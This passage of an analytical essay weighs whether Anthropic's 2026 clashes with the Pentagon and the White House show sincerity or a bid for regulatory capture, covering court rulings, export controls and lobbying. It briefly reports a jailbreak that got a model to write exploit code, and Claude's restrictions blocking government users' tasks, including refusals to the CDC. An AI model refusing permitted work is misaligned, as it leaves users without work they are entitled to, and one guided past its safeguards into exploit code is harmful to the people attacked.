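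Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. He argued in part that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons without people, given what a mistake might do. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not cover them. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

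Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, and he repeated the argument to the *New York Times* in February. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on 24 February. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. He also said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel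 companies to supply what national security needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

### The order to agencies and the two designations

President Trump replied at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before Hegseth's deadline. In a social media post, he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Department of War and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation in his own post and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as answering customers' emails.

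A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from certain government work. Hegseth signed the findings on 3 March under two laws. Congress wrote the older one in 2010 out of concern about foreign sabotage of sensitive military systems. The newer one dates from 2018, and Judge Gregory Katsas described it in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a case in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Congress gave that court sole power to review exclusions under the 2018 law, so Anthropic sued both there and in California on 9 March.

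| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or interference counts | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Judge suspended the designation on 26 March | Judges refused to suspend it on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

Agencies obeyed the president quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, withdrew Claude from its AI service on the day of the post. The Treasury and the State Department cut ties with Anthropic, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

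Other officials kept talking to the company. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and Lin cites press reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying it. She thought this conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

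### How far did OpenAI's limits match?

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The department therefore had a replacement from Anthropic's leading competitor, and outsiders could roughly compare Anthropic with another AI company that had reached a deal with the same customer.

The comparison's usefulness depends on the terms OpenAI accepted. In an internal memo that leaked to The Information, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater", and accused them of lying about it. He wrote the memo on the day OpenAI, a rival, took his customer, so it is poor evidence of what OpenAI accepted. Hegseth's January order is better evidence. If officials followed it, OpenAI's contract permitted any lawful use, and any safeguards in the contract had to be compatible with that permission.

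The companies' limits would then differ in substance, even if both companies described them in the same words. A ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to the law. Anthropic wanted its ban on mass surveillance to hold even where the law allowed it, because Amodei thought the law was out of date. The difference on autonomous weapons could be smaller or larger, depending on what OpenAI's technical safeguards prevented in practice.

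If OpenAI did obtain equivalent limits, then either Anthropic bargained badly or the department was punishing it for something other than the limits. Amodei favoured the second explanation in his memo, writing that the department disliked Anthropic because the company supported AI regulation, had not supported Trump, and had kept to its limits.

### How much money was at risk?

The contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. Its ceiling was $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, about 1.4 per cent of the $7 billion run-rate revenue that Amodei had reported in October 2025. The department had not promised to spend the full amount, and Anthropic's revenue was rising fast. If the department had simply stopped buying Claude, the lost income would hardly have affected the company.

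The larger risk was losing revenue from other customers that deal with the government. Anthropic's chief financial officer estimated the revenue at risk in 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars if customers took the penalties to cover only work for the department. The estimate rose to billions if they took the penalties to cover any company with a military contract, which includes many of the large businesses that buy AI. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the Washington case, gives the same range for the cancellations Anthropic warned of. In the California case, Anthropic said it would lose between 50 and 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department.

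Anthropic made these estimates while asking a court to suspend a government order, which required it to show serious harm that money could not later repair. It therefore had a strong reason to choose pessimistic assumptions. Lin called the figures unrebutted, which means that the government offered no evidence against them but does not mean that anyone checked them. The Washington judges, however, weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" against military needs during a conflict, and in April left the 2018 designation in force.

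The losses that had already happened were much smaller, as far as the court papers show.

| Loss | Had it happened? | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The July 2025 agreement | Accounts conflict | Up to $200 million over two years |
| A partner's project for the Food and Drug Administration | Yes, the partner switched to a rival model | Unstated; the partner's whole contract was worth millions a year |
| Deals with defence contractors | In part; many reviewed their use of Claude or looked to end it | No total |
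| Other business customers | More than 100 asked about the risk of dealing with Anthropic | No total |
| Revenue from defence-related clients | Threatened | 50 to 100 per cent of it |
| Company revenue in 2026 | Threatened | Hundreds of millions to billions of dollars |

The cost of the paused deals is the hardest to estimate. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, but they described their members' troubles as a group. A customer who pauses may come back, and answering a worried enquiry takes the company only time, unless the customer then leaves.

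Accounts disagree about whether the government cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. The Clearinghouse records that the department cancelled its contracts and began removing Claude from its systems. But the government's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated, and offered this as proof that the company had suffered little. She answered that the contracts had survived because of her injunction. The lawyers also pointed to reports of Anthropic's growth in April and June. Lin gave these little weight for the same reason, and she was right to, because growth under an injunction is a poor guide to what full enforcement would have done. The growth does suggest that the harm done before 26 March was not crippling.

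Anthropic described the danger again in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports a warning of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. The company's incentives were different here, because a large loss helps a plaintiff but can put off a buyer of shares. However, a company that hides a risk from investors may face lawsuits, so firms tend to list every danger they can think of. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) describes such warnings about government policy as routine, particularly for contractors. The prospectus supports the view that the danger had not passed by October, but it is weak support for any particular figure.

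### Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Nobody in either case argued that the department had to buy Claude. Lin wrote in her March injunction (reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*) that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the department could find a supplier willing to allow all lawful uses. The lawsuits were about what the government did beyond seeking another supplier.

On 27 August Lin ruled that the penalties were unlawful retaliation for speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects criticism of the government, and Anthropic had publicly criticised the department's views on AI. She relied partly on timing. The department had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years and praised its work. Nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute had reached the press, and the penalties came the day after Amodei's public statement.

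She also relied on what officials wrote. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric". In the four-page memo that justified the designation, Michael argued that the risk had grown because Anthropic was using the talks for public relations and had become hostile in the press.

Lin found little else to support the designation. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the department has installed it. The government then argued that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the department tests each new version before using it. She also found procedural faults. Regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the department used one from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. He finished it one business day after Hegseth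 announced the result.

Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor. She rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

### The appeals court's ruling against it

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law. Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found ample support for the department's fears. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped government users from completing tasks more than once. A recent argument over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

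Lin had treated similar incidents as minor. In one, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency on a fix. The argument over the military operation began with a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Before the government imposed any penalty, Amodei had told the department that he did not object to that use.

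The judges disagreed partly because the laws differ. An uncooperative American supplier fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". But the judges also disagreed about why the department acted, which was an issue in both cases.

Katsas accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy for AI regulation and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his reasoning at length. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had given it a contract anyway. The department kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when the company refused a contract term that the department considered essential.

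Both courts considered the same sequence of events. Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism, so a penalty that followed within a day could have been a response to either. Lin could point to a period when the department tolerated limits that Anthropic kept quietly, and Katsas to one when it tolerated Anthropic's loud campaigning. Neither had an example of a final refusal made in private, which would have separated the two explanations. The burden of proof therefore mattered. Lin required the government to show that it would have imposed the same penalties without the speech, while Katsas required Anthropic to show that the speech had caused them.

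The third appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented on the ground that the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion, so she never reached the question about speech, as Reason notes. She had already called the department's conduct a "spectacular overreach" in May, as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*. Two appeals judges therefore disagree with one trial judge about why the department acted, and Henderson took no position.

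On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, warning that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

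In the meantime, the ruling matters to other suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now know less about what might count as a supply chain risk. A company that refuses a similar clause next year will know that the government has excluded a supplier for refusing and won on appeal. Its refusal would be a stronger signal than Anthropic's, provided it gained no more from the publicity than Anthropic did.

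### What could Anthropic foresee on 26 February?

Of the four tests for a costly choice, this episode passes foresight most clearly. At the meeting two days earlier, Hegseth had plainly warned that a refusal might bring the main penalties: the designation, the break with the department and its affiliates, and the exclusion from other agencies. Lin held that Anthropic had no proper notice, but she meant legal notice, with a chance to answer the government's evidence.

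Some of what followed was harder to predict. Trump intervened personally, and Hegseth extended the ban to business that had nothing to do with the military. Anthropic also had reasons to doubt the threats. Hegseth had proposed to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it, and those positions were hard to reconcile. Anthropic had offered to help the department change suppliers, which gave it an easy alternative to carrying out the threats. Anthropic's lawyers may also have expected the courts to block the harshest measures, as Judge Lin later did.

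These doubts reduce the expected cost, possibly by a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that full enforcement would have cost Anthropic $3 billion in 2026. If its leaders thought there was an even chance that Hegseth would carry out the threat, and a 30 per cent chance that the courts would then fail to stop it in time, the expected loss was 0.5 × 0.3 × $3 billion, or $450 million. If they thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that he would carry it out, and the same chance that the courts would fail, the expected loss was $90 million, less than a year of the contract at its ceiling. We can't tell which case is closer from the estimates Anthropic later gave the courts, because it prepared them after Hegseth had carried out the threat. Either figure is in addition to the contract itself, which the company had to expect to lose.

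Anthropic chose to refuse, but the government chose the penalties, and the two courts disagree about which part of Anthropic's conduct led to them. If Katsas is right, the government excluded Anthropic for refusing the clause, a risk the company knowingly took to keep its limits. If Lin is right, the government penalised Anthropic for arguing in public, and an insincere company would have had more reason to want publicity than any other part of the episode. Katsas's ruling, which went against Anthropic, is therefore more useful to people who cite the refusal as a costly signal.

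Even if Katsas's reading is right, one can still suspect that the refusal was a public relations move. Michael made that accusation in his memo, and Claude downloads surged after the refusal. But Anthropic did not generate all the publicity. Hegseth was also talking to the press, and Amodei complained in his emails about officials' public statements.

The weakness of the two limits can support either side. Anthropic could neither enforce them nor observe a breach, so giving them up would have changed little that it could see. A company without principles might have conceded them and kept the customer. A critic could reply that the limits were more useful as symbols for Anthropic's brand than as safeguards. The email correspondence is some evidence against the critic, because Amodei argued at length and in technical detail in private, with only the department to impress.

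It is less clear whether Anthropic could undo its choice. It was still negotiating on 4 March, and a contract signed that week could have kept both limits or softened them. Lin concluded from a government filing that accepting the clause on 27 February would not have saved the company, because officials would still have distrusted it. Anthropic could not have known this, so its decision should be judged by Hegseth's offer to drop the threat in return for a signature.

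The public refusal also made it harder for Anthropic to back down. A company that has cited its conscience would face serious consequences for signing the same clause within months. In late October, eight months later, Nolan described Anthropic as still in open conflict with the government over defence work. Not all of its promises were as binding, since it loosened its main safety policy in the same week as the refusal.

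### Does a contract term bear on a charge about regulation?

The capture charge is about rules that favour Anthropic over its rivals. The clause Anthropic refused was a term in its own contract, so winning the argument would not have imposed a new law on OpenAI or Google. The refusal also let a rival take the business, rather than raising rivals' costs.

Neither court found that the government punished Anthropic for supporting regulation, though Amodei suggested this in his memo and some defenders might argue it. That motive would connect the episode directly to the charge of regulatory capture. The D.C. Circuit rejected the idea outright. Lin did find retaliation, but for Anthropic's criticism of the department's position on surveillance and weapons, and her findings do not depend on the company's support for laws like SB 53.

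The refusal can still be indirect evidence against the charge. Leaders who accept a loss to keep one stated limit are somewhat more likely to mean their other statements, including their warnings about AI. How much more likely depends on how often sincerity about one issue extends to others. A company could care a great deal about autonomous weapons and still choose which rules to ask for out of self-interest.

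A refusal can be much weaker evidence about regulatory capture than about whether leaders care about the military limits. In the earlier estimates, leaders who really care about the limits refuse with probability 0.6 and leaders who do not refuse with probability 0.2, a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose that 70 per cent of companies without a capture plan have leaders who care about such limits, and so do 50 per cent of companies with one. A company without a plan would then refuse with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48, and a company with a plan with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. The likelihood ratio on the capture charge is only 1.2, which would barely change an observer's view.

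A critic who thinks schemers rarely have any principles would lower the 50 per cent, and the refusal would then count for more. At 10 per cent, a company with a plan would refuse with probability 0.24, and the ratio would rise to 2. The refusal is also stronger evidence if a company seeking favours from the government had to keep its goodwill. But that argument rests on the quarrel with the administration and would apply whatever the contract had been about.

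The refusal fits rather well with one version of the charge, which is that Anthropic's leaders want to steer how governments use AI. Hegseth made a similar claim when he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. The main evidence came from Michael, who recalled Anthropic's leaders saying at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call them in real time to seek an exception to one of the limits. A general could reasonably object to making such a call during an operation. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the limits. Anthropic's offer to help the department leave also counts against Hegseth's description, because the company could not veto the decisions of a department that was free to buy elsewhere.

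## Would a company seeking capture fall out with the White House?

A company that wants regulation to favour it has to win over the officials who write or enforce the rules. Since January 2025, those officials at the federal level have worked for Donald Trump. Anthropic's defenders argue that a company seeking capture would have courted his administration. Anthropic instead backed a state law that his advisers disliked, opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and kept warning about a technology whose development he wanted to speed up.

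Losing this administration's favour is serious for an AI company. The executive branch buys AI, controls which technologies companies may export, and can open an investigation without asking Congress. It has wide discretion over these powers, so a hostile official can hurt a company without changing any rule. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, call a meeting with Trump "priceless for any company" because his moods and personal relationships count for so much. Anthropic's competitors seem to have agreed, as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google were at the president's side at a state dinner in September 2026.

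The argument depends on two claims: that Anthropic's positions really cost it influence, and that its leaders expected them to.

### The friction of 2025

In 2025 Anthropic quarrelled with some of Trump's advisers but kept its access to the administration. The Decoder noted that Amodei's reply to Sacks's attack that October made a point of stressing agreement. In it he endorsed the president's AI Action Plan and recalled "a good conversation" with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania. On 18 December Anthropic was among 24 companies that met officials to discuss the Genesis Mission, a presidential order directing the Department of Energy and other science agencies to adopt AI (Long, 2025, *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*). Amodei also visited Washington that month to mend relations.

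By the end of 2025, Anthropic's policy positions had drawn public insults and lost it some goodwill. A selfish company might have accepted that in exchange for a state law it liked. Nothing that had happened by then would have led its leaders to expect the government to take their best product off the market.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic stayed in contact with the rest of the government after the break over the Pentagon's terms in February. On 17 April Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The administration wanted wider access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking abilities, and called the meeting "productive and constructive", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to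 Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government early access to new models. The order allowed 30 days for this voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier version, a change that Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called a victory for the industry. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated 30 June, that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the order's approach. Counting back, that work began within days of the April meeting. Anthropic was suing one part of the administration while advising several others, so defenders can't say that its quarrels had left it without influence. The company did not say which parts of the order, if any, it had asked for.

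On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defending software. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the order as the first known American use of export control powers of this kind.

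The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and also sells competing models. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and in one case to write code exploiting one. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and found that all could produce the same code. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for any model built to write secure code.

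Accounts of the days before the order differ. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and calls the order a misunderstanding. Both accounts could be true. Amodei may have refused because he thought the flaw was trivial.

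Neither account makes the shutdown the kind of costly signal that defenders need. If Anthropic's account is right, the company neither foresaw nor chose the penalty. If Sacks's is right, Amodei took a risk, but he did so to keep a new product on sale despite a government safety request, which a company that cared only about revenue might also have done.

It is also unclear whether the order had anything to do with Anthropic's views on regulation. Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks denied any link to earlier disputes. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed readers to an Axios story that blamed personality clashes. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This suggests that they were worried about what the new models could do, whoever made them.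 But officials gave Anthropic an order that took effect immediately, rather than a request like OpenAI's.

### What the interruption cost

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after just under three weeks offline. Anthropic has not published the revenue it lost, but the sum was probably modest. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it. Those who fell back on the older Opus model still paid Anthropic, though at half the price for the same amount of output.

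The larger danger was to the stock market listing Anthropic was preparing. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated the damage by updating its financial model of Anthropic while the order was in force and again after it ended. The figures below come from its *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026).

| Forecast | Before the order | During the order | After its lifting |
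|---|---|---|---|
| Run-rate revenue in May 2027 (median) | $93 billion | $93 billion | Not updated |
| Market value 90 days after listing (median) | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |
| Market value 90 days after listing (pessimistic case) | $750 billion | $627 billion | About $720 billion |
| Chance of listing before 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% | Not updated |

The order hardly changed FutureSearch's median forecast. (FutureSearch attributed the small rise in median value to SpaceX's successful listing.) The order did make the bad outcomes in the forecast worse, but most of that effect was reversed when the order ended. These are one forecaster's judgements, but Anthropic's listing went ahead on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had forecast during the order. Even after the order ended, people knew that the government could switch off Anthropic's best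 product overnight.

Anthropic also made concessions. It trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but interrupts harmless coding work more often than before. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, a significant amount of computing power, and staff to work with them.

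### The warning to investors

In the prospectus it published on 26 October, Anthropic warns in general terms that its dealings with policymakers and its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that the possible consequences include investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for staff. Anthropic also mentions a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the chance that the export controls will return, but does not name Trump. It says that it has supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and expects to continue.

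Government agencies provide less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle, so the company has much more to fear from government regulation than from losing the government as a customer.

*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a warning that the rules Anthropic advocates could "slow our growth relative to competitors". That would be the opposite of raising rivals' costs, which is what the capture charge accuses Anthropic of seeking. Defenders may be tempted to treat the warning as proof that the company expects to lose by its own proposals.

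The warning is much weaker evidence than that. Firms tend to list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, and Nolan counted about 94 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's roughly 300-page filing. If Anthropic's lawyers thought a rule had a 10 per cent chance of hurting the company and a 90 per cent chance of hurting its rivals more, they would still have had reason to mention the first possibility in the risk section, but not the second. A sincere company and one seeking capture would therefore publish much the same warning, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

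The October 2026 prospectus also came too late to show what Anthropic's leaders expected when they endorsed SB 53 a year earlier. By the time it appeared, the government had already excluded Anthropic from defence work and shut down two of its models, so anyone could see that backlash was possible. The prospectus will be more useful for judging what the leaders do next. Because it told investors that Anthropic's advocacy may provoke the government, neither Anthropic nor its critics can later claim that the company failed to foresee a backlash.

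### Were there other routes to favourable rules?

Critics reply that a company at odds with the White House can still seek the rules it wants from Congress, the states or the next administration. Lansing thinks Anthropic wants to keep control of regulation, and points to the California bills it chose to support and the federal bill it has circulated on Capitol Hill.

Events in 2025 give this reply some support. California was passing binding rules for AI developers, and the federal government was not. In July the Senate voted to drop the moratorium, which showed that Congress would not always protect AI companies from state laws. A company that wanted a particular law therefore had good reason to seek it in California, even if that annoyed the White House.

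The reply explains why a scheming company might risk the president's displeasure, but that displeasure could still harm the company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department did not need Congress or a state to close Fable 5. The meetings in December and April and the ten weeks of work on the June order also suggest that Anthropic had not given up on this administration. It seems to have sought influence wherever it could, as most large companies do.

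A rough calculation shows how much the reply weakens the defence. Suppose a company with no capture plan would keep to positions that anger the White House with probability 0.5, and a company whose plan depends on the White House would do so with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 5, which is fairly strong evidence against a plan. But if half of all companies with a plan rely on Congress or the states instead, and are as willing to anger the president as a company with no plan, the probability for all companies with a plan rises to 0.3. The ratio then falls to about 1.7, so the quarrel counts only slightly in Anthropic's favour.

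### A failed bid or a sacrifice?

Losing favour is a sacrifice only if the company could have kept it. Critics can argue that Anthropic wanted the administration's goodwill, tried to get it, and failed because it was bad at lobbying. Its repeated efforts to repair the relationship and its surprise in June both fit that account.

The reply fits the export controls, which came ten days after an executive order that Anthropic had helped officials develop, but it fits the late summer of 2026 poorly. Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models only weeks before the company filed to go public, as PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) noted. Trump's policy was to accelerate AI, and he had shown in February what he was prepared to do to Anthropic. He spent weeks dismissing the idea of a slowdown, and in September mocked Amodei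 online as a "perfect little angel". A company seeking the president's favour would hardly have chosen that subject at that time.

So the essay is better evidence of sincerity than the shutdown, although it cost far less, because Amodei chose to publish it and could foresee the reaction. A critic can still answer that a slowdown might help a company that is already ahead by making it harder for competitors to catch up. One analyst quoted by Roytburg in June called Anthropic the clear leader. But whether a slowdown would preserve that lead depends on how a government wrote and enforced it, and a rule aimed at the most advanced models would restrict the leader first.

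### Did the warnings bring the controls?

Sacks instead blamed Anthropic's trouble in June on the company's own warnings. He wrote that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation, so it could hardly call a jailbreak of the same class of model minor (New Kerala, 2026).

The sequence of events partly supports him. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), by 5 May a White House that had set out to free AI from government constraints was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models, and Mythos was a cause. The executive order and the export controls followed within six weeks. However, officials were reacting to what the model could do as well as to what Anthropic said about it, and they would probably have worried about its hacking abilities even if the company had kept quiet.

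This explanation weakens the charge that the warnings are a deliberate plan more than it weakens the case for Anthropic's sincerity. A company that spreads fear to burden its rivals has made a bad mistake if the first heavy restriction falls on its own newest model. The order is also direct evidence that Anthropic had not captured the Commerce Department, whatever it may have wanted. But a plan can fail, and the strict definition of capture separates what a company intends from what it achieves.

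Even after it became the target of government control, Anthropic repeated in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. But a company could easily accept that principle while contesting the only case in which anyone had applied it.

Anthropic's next proposal gives critics a stronger argument. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. One criterion is how much the jailbreak adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including weaker models. This criterion is sensible, but it was also Anthropic's own defence in June, and the flaw that Amazon found would have scored low under such a standard. Anthropic wants the eventual rules written into law and applied equally to all leading developers. If that happens,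 regulators will judge its products by a test it helped to write, and the agency involved relies on Anthropic's staff and computers for some of the testing.

### The thaw of autumn 2026

Relations improved suddenly in late September. After Amodei missed the state dinner because of a scheduling conflict, Trump invited him to a private one, according to Curi and Caputo. Only days earlier, Trump's allies had sent the White House talking points about Amodei's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI. Trump and Amodei dined on 27 September, their first one-on-one meeting. They reportedly discussed regulation, but neither side has published what they said.

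Trump did not change his AI policy for the dinner. Hours beforehand, he summed up his view of AI as "Let's go and let's win" (Constantin, 2026, *Let's go and let's win*). Two days later, Amodei joined other technology executives at the White House for the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies agreed to voluntary safety standards, including independent audits, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

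Amodei had just called for a slowdown, so attending was a compromise, and defenders who count his quarrels with Trump should count it too. The accord may also be closer to capture than anything Anthropic gained by quarrelling. If AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, a pact that leaves the companies to police themselves could be the kind of weak regulation that Carpenter and Moss call corrosive. But Anthropic did not give up its public position to get the invitation. In its prospectus, published four weeks later, Anthropic says it will keep advocating oversight of advanced AI, particularly industry-wide standards for using AI to speed up AI development.

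The improvement in relations suggests that the loss of access was less lasting than it looked in June. Amodei regained access to the president about three and a half months after the shutdown, without withdrawing his warnings. If Anthropic's leaders had guessed that Trump's hostility would pass, they would have expected provoking it to do the company much less harm, and an insincere company could more easily have behaved the same way. There is no evidence that they did guess this, and they had little reason to. Earlier signs of warmth had faded quickly. For example, the export controls came eight weeks after the April meeting.

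The dinner did not end the dispute with the Pentagon either. The D.C. Circuit had upheld Anthropic's exclusion two days earlier, and the government did not withdraw it after the dinner.

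## What does Anthropic's stand on preemption show?

Through much of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic resisted attempts by Republicans in Washington to override state AI laws, even though those laws bind it as well as its competitors. Anthropic's defenders count this as a sacrifice, because a large company usually prefers one national rule to fifty state ones. But in October 2026 a leak revealed that Anthropic had drafted a federal bill that would itself override some state laws.

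### From a ten-year ban to a three-year one

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing almost any state law aimed at AI models or automated decisions. The bill put no federal rules in their place. Amodei argued against the moratorium in the *New York Times* that June, saying that AI was changing too fast for a ten-year ban and that Congress should instead make developers publish how they test their models and limit the risks. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

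The vote was too lopsided to show much about Anthropic's influence. State attorneys general from both parties had also campaigned against the moratorium. Anthropic was much more isolated within the industry. OpenAI and Google had asked the White House that March for federal relief from state rules on advanced models, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supported the moratorium.

In December 2025, after Congress declined to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft on 4 June 2026 that would preempt state laws for three years. In return, large developers would have to address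 and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, while states could not enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the draft required audits of Anthropic and its main rivals twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

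Anthropic responded six days later by telling Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). The same day, Amodei proposed mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that these proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance.

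Anthropic has therefore never opposed preemption in all circumstances. It objected to Congress taking away state laws without putting a strong federal one in their place.

### A sacrifice or a self-serving stand?

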